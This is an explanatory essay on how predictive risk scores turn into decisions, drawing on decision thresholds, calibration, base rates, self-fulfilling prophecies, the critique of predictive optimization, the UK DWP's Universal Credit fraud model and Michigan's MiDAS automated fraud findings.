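# Treating predictions as decisions: how systems that output scores come to drive action without review

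## What separates a prediction from a decision?

A predictive model is software that estimates something unknown about a case from the facts on file. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and benefit agencies to estimate which claims are fraudulent. Each estimate is a prediction. It becomes a score when the model turns it into a number, rank or category and passes it to a person or another program. A decision, by contrast, is the choice of one action over its alternatives, such as stopping a payment instead of making it. That choice depends on the prediction, but also on how each action would affect people and how much those effects matter.

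It is easy to confuse a prediction with a decision. For example, a model gives a claim a high score, the payment stops, and afterwards nobody can name the person who chose to stop it. Statisticians, lawyers and computer scientists have studied how this happens, how well people judge cases when they can see a score, and which laws and working arrangements preserve a real human choice.

### From data to effect

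Suppose a benefit agency wants to catch fraud, and an analyst trains a model on past claims that its investigators marked as fraudulent or honest. These labels are a stand-in for fraud, since investigators make mistakes. The model gives a new claim a score of 0.7, meaning a 70% chance of fraud. The agency has set a threshold of 0.6, and the payment system withholds the money for any claim that scores above it, including this one. This may stop a fraudulent payment or leave an honest claimant unable to pay the rent. The chain runs from data to model, score, threshold, action and effect. The decision rule is the full mapping from scores to actions, including thresholds, defaults and exceptions.

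*From Data to Knowledge to Action* (2020) describes a sequence that runs from data to predictive models to "decision analysis", which weighs the costs and benefits of different actions. Often, little of that last step is done. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) study plug-in prediction, where the decision-maker estimates a probability from data and then acts as if the estimate were accurate. The two economists complain that researchers have commonly treated prediction as a self-contained problem and judged models by how closely they match observed outcomes rather than by the decisions that follow.

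A prediction produces only a score. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, by Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, explains that a decision changes somebody's situation, while a prediction changes nothing until a rule attaches an action to it. In their example, a bank considers its interest rate and business strategy as well as the chance of repayment, so two banks with the same model can lend to different people. They apply the same distinction to COMPAS, a reoffending score that American judges consult, and argue that the racial discrimination critics found in it arises only when judges act on the scores. This is correct but incomplete, because a judge who acts sensibly on a skewed estimate will still treat people badly. The paper does hold the model's builders responsible for producing an estimate that is not skewed.

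### What a decision adds

A score of 0.7 does not specify what to do. The agency could pay the claim, stop it, pay now and check later, ask for a bank statement, or refer the case to a person instead of letting the decision rule settle it. *From Data to Knowledge to Action* treats gathering more information as a decision, with its own costs and delays. If the software offers only "pay" and "stop", someone has already ruled out the other options. The agency also cannot tell from the chance of fraud what stopping the payment would achieve.

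Stopping an honest claim is a false positive, and paying a fraudulent one is a false negative. No amount of data about who commits fraud can establish how bad one error is compared with the other. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests AI language models on this problem. Some of its scenarios give the cost of one error but not the other. For example, one gives the price of an insurance premium but not the cost of an uninsured failure. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision.

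Someone also has to answer for the decision. Scantamburlo and colleagues observe that the people who build a model and the people who act on it often work in different departments or companies. They hold the builders responsible for a robust estimate and for information about how it performs, and the decision-maker responsible for the decision and its consequences. These roles can overlap, as when a credit agency builds a bank's preferences into its own model. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, warn that software tends to disperse accountability until "the decision seems to be made by no one". At the benefit agency, the manager who set the cutoff at 0.6 two years ago has since changed jobs, the analyst can say that she only supplied a probability, and the officer can say that the system stopped the payment.

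### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose the agency can only pay a claim or stop it, and can put a figure on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of stopping an honest claim, and C_FN the cost of paying a fraudulent one. Assume correct actions cost nothing.

If the agency stops the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it pays, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Stopping is the better choice when

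(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form of this rule and pointed out that the whole table of costs can be reduced to a single number when making the decision. Doubling both costs doesn't change the decision, because it depends only on their ratio.

| Cost of wrongly stopping a payment | Cost of missing a fraud | Stop the payment above | Claim with a score of 0.7 |
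|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | Pay |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Stop |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Stop |

The claimant and the evidence are the same in every row, so whoever sets the threshold has already decided every claim, including those not yet filed. An officer who later stops a payment because it was "over the line" is carrying out that decision.

Quite often nobody sets the threshold. Elkan noted that standard learning algorithms, which aim at accuracy, implicitly use 0.5. That is still the default in scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, although the library's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls it "most likely not optimal". Its worked example uses German credit data in which mistaking a bad borrower for a good one costs five times as much as the opposite mistake. By the formula, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above one in six, but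 a lender who leaves the threshold at 0.5 will accept people with a 49% risk.

If an organisation has set a threshold without stating how bad it considers each kind of error, the formula can be worked backwards to find the ratio the threshold implies. Our agency's threshold of 0.6 implies that wrongly stopping a payment is one and a half times as bad as missing a fraud. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs once a patient's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. Under the formula, that threshold would mean counting a missed cancer as about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary course of drugs, though the threshold alone doesn't show whether the guideline's writers reasoned this way.

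Applying the same threshold to everyone is another choice. Elkan illustrates this with credit cards, where the costs depend on the size of the purchase. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the card company, and refusing an honest one loses it $20 in goodwill. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, while approving an honest one earns 2%. The company should therefore refuse a $10 purchase only if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%, so it can be rational to refuse a large purchase that is almost certainly honest. By the same logic, a benefit agency that uses a single threshold treats a stopped payment as equally harmful to a claimant with savings and a claimant with none.

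All this assumes that the costs can be quantified. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (2023) acknowledges that decision theorists know how difficult this is, and it is hard to say how many pounds of undetected fraud equal one family's missed rent. But an agency that never makes this comparison explicitly still uses a threshold, and that threshold implies a relative weight for each harm.

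Staffing sometimes determines the threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts thresholds that depend on predictive performance or cost ratios with thresholds that match the capacity available. If the agency's officers can check 500 claims a week, it sends them the 500 highest scores, and the cut-off rises when fewer officers are available. This is a sensible way to ration officers' time, but it would make little sense as a way to decide whose payments to stop, because the cut-off depends on how many officers are working.

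Dominitz and Manski point out that the cost-based threshold is only as good as the probability the agency compares with it. They measure regret, which is the chance of picking the worse action multiplied by the loss when that happens. With a correctly specified model, unlimited data and the cost-based threshold, the largest possible regret is zero. With a misspecified model it is commonly above zero, and a different threshold may do better. In their computations, where they could assume that risk never falls as the observed characteristic rises, a well-chosen threshold often brought the regret of a misspecified model close to zero.

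### Base rates and calibration

Because fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate model can flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims and 1% of them are fraudulent (the base rate). The model catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones, so only about 15% of its 5,850 flags are correct.

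Whether the agency should act on such flags again depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed fraud counts as one unit of harm and a wrongly stopped payment as nine, stopping every flagged payment does 44,550 units of harm to honest claimants, plus 100 from the frauds the model misses. Paying everyone does only 1,000, so the agency would do far better without the model. If the weights are reversed, stopping every flagged payment does 5,850 units of harm and paying everyone does 9,000, so the model is worth using even though its accuracy is the same.

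Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to assess requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants can request an advance while they wait for their first payment. According to the transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the output is a probability that the request is fraudulent. The record doesn't give a threshold for acting on that probability or say how serious a false alarm or a missed fraud would be. In its fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department found the model 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent requests than a random sample. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fraud is. If 1% of the sample were fraudulent, fewer than 3% of flags would be right; if 20% were, 58% would be.

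In a letter to MPs, DWP reported that over three years its staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model identified as high-risk, which directly saved less than £5 million. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculated that this was about 2,300 rejections a year, under 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told him that the figures raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The department answered that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always make the final decision. Readers can't work out from either side's figures how many honest claimants the model flagged alongside those 7,000 requests, which they would need to know to compare the costs.

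Calculating a threshold also assumes that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of fraud. A model is calibrated if, among the claims it scores at 0.7, about 70 in every 100 turn out to be fraudulent and the other 30 honest, and likewise at every other score. As *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains, calibration lets the decision-maker account for costs after training by moving the threshold without changing the model. Many scores are not calibrated. Cen, Siderius and colleagues point out in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* that the outputs of many popular neural networks are treated as probabilities simply because they fall between 0 and 1. A model can also rank claims well and still get the probabilities wrong. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1 although their order is mostly right. Such a model could find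 the agency's 500 most suspicious claims, but no one would know what chance of fraud a threshold of 0.9 represented until they had checked its scores against outcomes.

Training data can spoil calibration. Because fraud is rare, an analyst may train the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims. Elkan proved how to correct a probability when the base rate changes, provided that fraudulent claims and honest claims each look the same as before. If a model trained on the half-and-half sample gives a claim a score of 0.9, but only 1% of claims are fraudulent where the model is used, the corrected probability is about 8%. An agency that set its threshold just under 0.9 to protect honest claimants would stop payments to people who were very probably honest.

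A score can also mean different things for different groups. DWP found that its model was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. This gap does not prove that the scores were miscalibrated, since one group's scores may cluster just above the threshold and the other's well above it. The department still concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for some ages, and committed to retraining it.

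### Inform, recommend, trigger

Organisations connect scores to actions in three main ways. A score can inform a decision, as one piece of evidence among others with no action attached to it. The officer reads the file, sees 0.7 and decides what to do. A score can lead to a recommendation, when the system has already applied a threshold and proposes an action that the officer can accept or override. A score can also trigger an action without anyone choosing it in that case. A risk prediction informs a judge's decision at a bail hearing, the breast cancer guideline recommends an action, and a score usually triggers the refusal when a card payment fails at the till.

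A score can inform, recommend or trigger an action, and a quick way to tell which is to ask what happens if the officer does nothing. If the score only informs, no action follows, whereas if it triggers an action, the payment stops. If it recommends, the outcome depends on the default, so the default deserves as much attention as the threshold.

A decision point is a step at which a person settles what happens and has the authority, information and time to choose otherwise. Checking for one is a more reliable test than looking for a human somewhere in the process. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that either people or software can apply a rule learned from data, because the machine has automated the making of the rule. An officer ordered to stop every claim that scores above 0.6 applies the rule as software would, without the authority to choose otherwise.

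The same score can affect a case in several ways. At DWP, a high score triggers a referral, and an employee then reviews the evidence and approves or declines the advance. The employee does not see the score or know that the model sent the case, and the department mixes in control cases to guard against bias. This design is more careful than most because the score does not inform the payment decision. Even so, high-risk requests that staff approve take a median of one day longer to pay. The department considers this delay minimal, and perhaps it is, though these are people asking for money early. Requests that no fraud control picks out go through automatically, so DWP's description of the arrangement as involving "no automated decision making" fits the refusals better than the approvals.

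Interpreting official statements about such systems requires knowing which step between prediction and action they describe. In October 2026, Lilian Greenwood, answering for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), told MPs that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that picks existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The statement and the trial are compatible, since a review need not be a fraud investigation. But choosing whom to review is also an action that a claimant may find stressful.

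A decision point can disappear in three ways. First, there may be no person involved, as when a payment system stops the money once a score crosses the threshold. Second, a person may be involved but not decide, such as an officer who has a few minutes for each file and confirms whatever the screen proposes. Third, the score may settle the outcome before the person sees the case. For example, an agency may suspend a payment because of a flag, and by the time a conscientious officer opens the file and finds nothing wrong, the claimant has already missed a rent payment.

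## Why can an accurate prediction still be a poor guide to action?

Even if the benefit agency fixes all of this, an officer still can't tell from the chance of fraud what stopping a payment would achieve. For some decisions this hardly matters, because a good forecast is enough.

### When a forecast is enough

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. A policymaker facing a drought is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. She needs only a forecast, because the umbrella will keep her dry but has no effect on the weather.

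Their formula makes the distinction exact. Let π be the payoff, Y the outcome (rain) and X the action. Then

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X).

An action's value has two parts. The first is its direct value, which for an umbrella depends on whether it rains, so someone has to predict the rain. The second is the value of any change the action makes to the outcome, and estimating it takes evidence about cause and effect. An umbrella has only direct value because it doesn't affect the rain, while a rain dance is worth nothing apart from any rain it brings. Kleinberg and his co-authors call decisions like the umbrella one prediction policy problems, and think economists have neglected them.

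Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. An operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so surgery is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on 65,395 patients who had the operation in 2010 and tested it on another 32,695. They ignored deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth the model rated riskiest, 24% did. They then simulated giving these patients' operations to lower-risk patients who were eligible but had not had surgery. Across Medicare, the change would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

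*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that postponing hip replacements for the patients with the highest predicted risk of death would mean almost four mistaken postponements for every futile operation avoided. It also objects that the model predicts who will die, not who will gain most from a new hip. Kleinberg and his co-authors had partly anticipated this second objection by checking whether the riskiest patients had made more visits for joint pain, physiotherapy or injections, and they found no significant difference. The check was sensible, but the number of physiotherapy appointments is only a rough measure of how much a patient wants to walk without pain.

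Wang and her co-authors say they have never come across a real umbrella problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible candidate, a Los Angeles scheme that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them cash. If the cash works for nearly everyone, the scheme only needs to find the right people, but few interventions are that reliable.

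### High risk, little benefit

A school may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't keep her there if she is leaving because she is about to move to another city. This example, from Wang and colleagues, shows that a person at high risk may not benefit from an intervention. A risk score estimates the average outcome without the intervention for people with given characteristics, whereas the benefit is the average difference between their outcomes with and without it. Suppose tutoring would raise one student's chance of graduating from 40% to 42%, and another's from 70% to 85%. A school that prioritizes students by risk will tutor the first student, although the second would benefit more.

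Since 2012, Wisconsin has used a Dropout Early Warning System to predict whether each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 eighth-graders and found that the system ranked them well. About 97% of the students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

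The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the label helped students. The state labels a student high-risk when the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about three percentage points, falls below 78.5%. Students just above and just below that line are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation there would be an effect of the label and whatever help followed it. Among 1,888 students close to the line, the high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The system may therefore have helped a fair amount or not at all. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to do much about a high-risk label. That would be a different problem from picking students whom help cannot reach.

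They also questioned whether the state needed individual scores. A second model, which used only facts about schools and districts, picked out a high-risk group with a 68% graduation rate, compared with 61% for the group picked by a model that also used individual records. If an intervention raises the graduation rate by the same number of points in either group, the state gains as much from the cruder model. As far as their data allowed them to check, the researchers found no sign that the label's effect differed much between groups of students, but their estimates were uncertain enough to miss a real difference. School-level targeting would also miss struggling students in good districts. But it allows interventions such as smaller classes, which a state can't arrange for one pupil. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

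Liu and colleagues describe a study of an American unemployment benefit scheme that scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they would probably stay on benefits, and sent the high scorers to compulsory employment services. The predictions were better than those of earlier models in other states, but they were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that advising students on the basis of their data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Risk scores can therefore be part of an effective programme, but their accuracy doesn't show whether the programme will work.

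There can also be moral reasons to help the people at greatest risk even when others would gain more, and many people would defend a housing service that puts the most vulnerable first. But this is a choice about whom to favour, and an organisation that sorts people only by risk makes that choice without discussing it.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can only be trained to predict an outcome that someone has recorded, and this is often only a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. Obermeyer and Mullainathan, two of the researchers behind the joint-replacement example, later helped expose the best-known case of this problem. American health systems run programmes that give extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need. Many chose these patients using software that predicted future healthcare costs, because billing records contain costs and sicker people tend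 to cost more.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get to a clinic and costs $7,000. A programme for patients with predicted costs above $10,000 will admit the first and turn away the second, even if both predictions are exactly right. According to Liu and colleagues, this happened along racial lines, because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care and so typically cost less than white patients with similar needs. The software looked well calibrated for both groups when evaluators checked it against costs. The disparity appeared only when researchers checked the software against more direct measures of health.

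So a better model of costs would not have helped, and might have reproduced the gap more closely. The hospitals could measure health directly with some effort, but courts have a harder problem because nobody can observe all the crimes that defendants commit. Their risk tools predict re-arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. The benefit agency's fraud labels have a similar weakness.

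### Risk hidden by past treatment

Even when a model predicts the outcome that matters, the records it learns from reflect the treatment people received. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than other patients. Those with asthma had done better because hospitals were more likely to put them in intensive care, not because asthma protected them.

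Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 10% of other patients die on an ordinary ward. The hospital's records contain only the 5% and 10% rates, so a model trained on them will correctly predict that asthma patients are less likely to die. If the hospital then reserves intensive care for patients with high predicted risk, asthma patients will lose that care and their death rate will rise to 20%.

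One remedy is to predict a patient's outcome separately under each possible treatment. This requires records of similar patients who received different treatments, and no such records exist if every asthma patient went to intensive care. Lenders have the same problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The records can also go out of date. Liu and her co-authors cite the term "zombie predictions" for court risk scores that ignore recent reforms and so overestimate how dangerous defendants are.

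### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of the side effects, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit more.

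The paper sets this out in symbols, and the numbers here are made up. A hospital gave radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. After six months, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group were alive. A model based on these results predicts a 70% chance of survival for the slow group and 50% for the fast group, and the hospital now treats only patients above 60%. Radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours, so 70 in every 100 of those patients still survive. In the fast group, which no longer gets radiotherapy, survivors fall from 50 to 30 in every 100.

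The policy has caused 20 more deaths, yet the model now appears more accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the gap between the two groups' survival rates has widened.

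A useful model can also become less accurate because people act on its predictions. Suppose a model labels 100 people as being at high risk of a heart attack and 100 as low risk, and that without treatment 40 of the first group and 10 of the second would have one. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks to 10. Both groups now have the same number of heart attacks, so the model's labels no longer predict who is more likely to have one, and anyone monitoring only its accuracy might withdraw it.

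| Policy | Result before | Result after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy only for patients likely to live longest | 120 survivors | 100 survivors | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Preventive drug for people at high risk | 50 heart attacks | 20 heart attacks | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Checking calibration would catch the change in both cases, since the model predicted a 50% chance of survival for the fast-tumour patients and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it has not changed anyone's outcome. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. A retrained model would give the fast-tumour patients a 30% chance, the figures would match again, and the hospital would have even less reason to treat them.

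The proofs assume a single yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. Simulations suggest that the problem can arise without unusually strong treatment effects, though they don't show how often it occurs in real hospitals. Outside medicine, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can make reoffending more likely. They also discuss a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts whether a child will enter foster care. A high score brings the family more scrutiny, which makes foster care more likely.

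### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan think these problems are serious enough to count against a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimization. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person, then use that prediction to make a decision about that person. The definition excludes software that sends police to particular streets, because it doesn't make decisions about individuals. It also excludes software that applies eligibility rules written by hand. The benefit agency's fraud model is a borderline case because it estimates something that is already true or false.

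They raise seven objections. Three cover ground already described: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the recorded outcome may differ from the real goal, and the training data may not match the people the system judges. The other four are:

- Social outcomes are hard to predict. Epic, an American health software company, said its sepsis model had an AUC of at least 0.76, but an outside study measured 0.63.
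- Better engineering can't remove unequal performance between groups. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated but imperfect score can't give both the same rate of false positives.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and providing explanations and appeals uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
- People adapt to the score. One proposal would have allocated donated kidneys by predicted years of life gained, which could have rewarded patients for letting their kidneys fail while they were young.

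The authors reviewed 387 news reports, papers, web pages and other sources to see how widely the objections apply. They found 47 likely examples and studied eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and life insurance. They report at least partial evidence for every objection against every tool, but in 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence is only partial or circumstantial, including all seven for the life insurance tool. They reasonably blame developers' secrecy for much of this. They also chose the eight tools for their importance and for having enough documentation, so the sample can't show how common the flaws are among all such systems. Some objections are also weaker for some tools. Wisconsin's system, for example, predicted dropout fairly well.

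They conclude that such systems are "illegitimate by default", which shifts the burden of proof. At present, critics have to show that a system does harm. Under this proposal, developers and the organisations using their tools would have to answer each objection before deployment, using a list of 27 questions. They accept that some systems would pass, and that a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday has little to justify. They ask more of a system when a government runs it, when people can't go elsewhere, and when it imposes burdens instead of handing out opportunities.

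### Compared with what?

People who decide without software can make the same mistakes. A judge setting bail on her own is still predicting, can't see unrecorded crimes, and never learns what the defendants she jailed would have done. She can also make reoffending more likely by setting bail too high. A caseworker who helps whoever seems worst off is choosing people by their risk rather than by how much they would benefit. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues add in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal.

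Wang and her co-authors accept that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and that officials rarely test the rules they write. But they see other options besides a model and a judge's instinct. American states, for example, rationed the first COVID-19 vaccines by broad categories such as age and occupation, which people could understand and argue about. Where nobody can predict merit well, institutions that choose among qualified applicants by lottery are at least honest about that.

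The reply is strong against any suggestion that removing the model makes a decision legitimate. It is weaker as a defence of a particular system, because the developer still has to show that the system does better than the people or rules it replaces. Some evidence is favourable. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each offered a "free lunch", with large benefits at no net public cost. They still call for more development and careful evaluation, and do not conclude that governments should necessarily expand these programmes. Putting the burden of proof on developers therefore seems right for high-stakes decisions, provided critics hold the existing arrangement to the same standard.

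Liu and colleagues describe what that proof might look like. Their paper, whose more than thirty authors include Perdomo and all four critics of predictive optimization, treats introducing a prediction system as a change of policy, so testing the model on old records is only a start. An evaluator must also find out whether the score changes what staff decide, and whether those decisions improve people's lives compared with what the organisation would otherwise have done. The alternative might be an official's discretion, a simple rule or spending the money on more places in the programme.

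The most convincing way to measure a score's effect is to randomise who sees it. The benefit agency could give the score to a random half of its officers, then compare how much fraud each half stopped and how many honest claimants lost money. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors recommend the same design for hospitals, with only some clinicians seeing the model's predictions. Trials are slow and expensive, and withholding help at random can be hard to defend. Where a trial is impossible, evaluators can compare results before and after the system is introduced, although other changes may distort the comparison. They can also compare cases just above and below a threshold, as in Wisconsin, but this gives little evidence about people far from the threshold.

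Trials can also uncover failures unrelated to the model. In one large pilot, researchers randomised which caseworkers could use a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The tool estimated benefit instead of risk, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

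## How does a flag become a penalty with no person involved?

Those caseworkers could ignore the tool because it only made recommendations. Other systems act on their own output, and the people affected find out afterwards. Michigan's unemployment agency used one to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and Uber used another to suspend drivers.

### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

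Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software checked for fraud by comparing what claimants told the agency with what employers reported. Five former claimants later sued over it, and the most detailed account of how it worked is in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

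The process usually began with a mismatch. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, described a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned each week, so the figures differed. An official could have checked whether the totals agreed, but MiDAS treated the difference as a sign of fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

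The agency created other mismatches itself by averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging turns her $6,000 into about $460 a week for all thirteen weeks, so she seems to have hidden earnings in seven of them. Khadija Cole, one of the claimants who sued, says this happened to her. According to the agency's notice, she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. An official could have asked her employer which weeks she had worked.

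MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in an earlier opinion that the software was searching claims from the previous six years, so the questionnaires often went to people who no longer received benefits. Some went to online accounts that their owners had stopped using, and in some cases the system sent nothing.

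If a claimant did not reply, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. An official could have telephoned, written to another address, or concluded only that the agency had overpaid. *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) quotes a state audit of 60 fraud findings, in 46 of which the claimant had not responded. The auditors accepted that the agency had met the official contact requirements, but it had not warned claimants that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud.

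Replying did not always help. The form asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. A claimant who answered "no" to the first question could still receive a fraud finding for ticking the wrong reason on the second, such as needing the money. An official might have seen that as an ordinary answer from an unemployed person. MiDAS could not determine whether a claimant had meant to deceive the agency, although intent separates fraud from a mistake.

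The software usually made its findings at night. The case of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant who sued, went from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Employees had opened both her case and Cole's, and the companies that worked on MiDAS argued that a person had therefore decided most of the claimants' cases. The judge was not persuaded. Staff and software applied the same rules, which required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to reply, so an employee who opened such a case could not change the result.

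### From the finding to the debt

The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Gerdes, a bankruptcy lawyer, gives the example of a $6,000 overpayment that becomes a $30,000 debt. The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. MiDAS sent claimants two different notices with the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought they had acted intentionally.

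Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they did not, MiDAS automatically demanded payment and then intercepted their tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages. An official could have checked whether the claimant knew about the debt. Mendyk had moved, and the post office returned several of the agency's letters. The agency still collected $5,983.71 from her between 2014 and 2016, and she says she learned of the findings only in 2017.

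The manager of the collections unit testified that she had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers who questioned the fraud finding itself to hang up and call customer service, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency and ignoring letters in her online account, and Mendyk accepted that she had misreported her wages, though she said it was a mistake. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023, published on FindLaw), a federal appeals court viewed the agency's procedures more favorably. It pointed out that the four remaining claimants had received notices, could have appealed at several levels, and lost money only months or years later. The court dismissed the claims against two supervisors because no clearly established law had forbidden what they did. It did not decide whether the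 forms were constitutional.

The agency's treatment of Grant Bauserman is harder to defend, because he did what the notice asked. The agency billed him for $19,910 in December 2014, and he protested in time. The state's hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before dealing with his protest. In September it reviewed the information he had supplied, declared its findings "null and void", and later returned the money.

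Bauserman and others sued the state. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the agency had broken the law. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement. According to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the claimants had by then waited nearly nine years.

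### How many of the findings were wrong?

State reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made by itself, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This is the source of the best-known figure, 93%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later examined every fraud case from the period that had not gone to appeal, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

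| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings in all and set out to refund more than $20.8 million. The cases it had sent to investigators may have differed from the rest, so the table can't show how much effect the investigators had. But a 44% reversal rate is poor for findings a person had examined.

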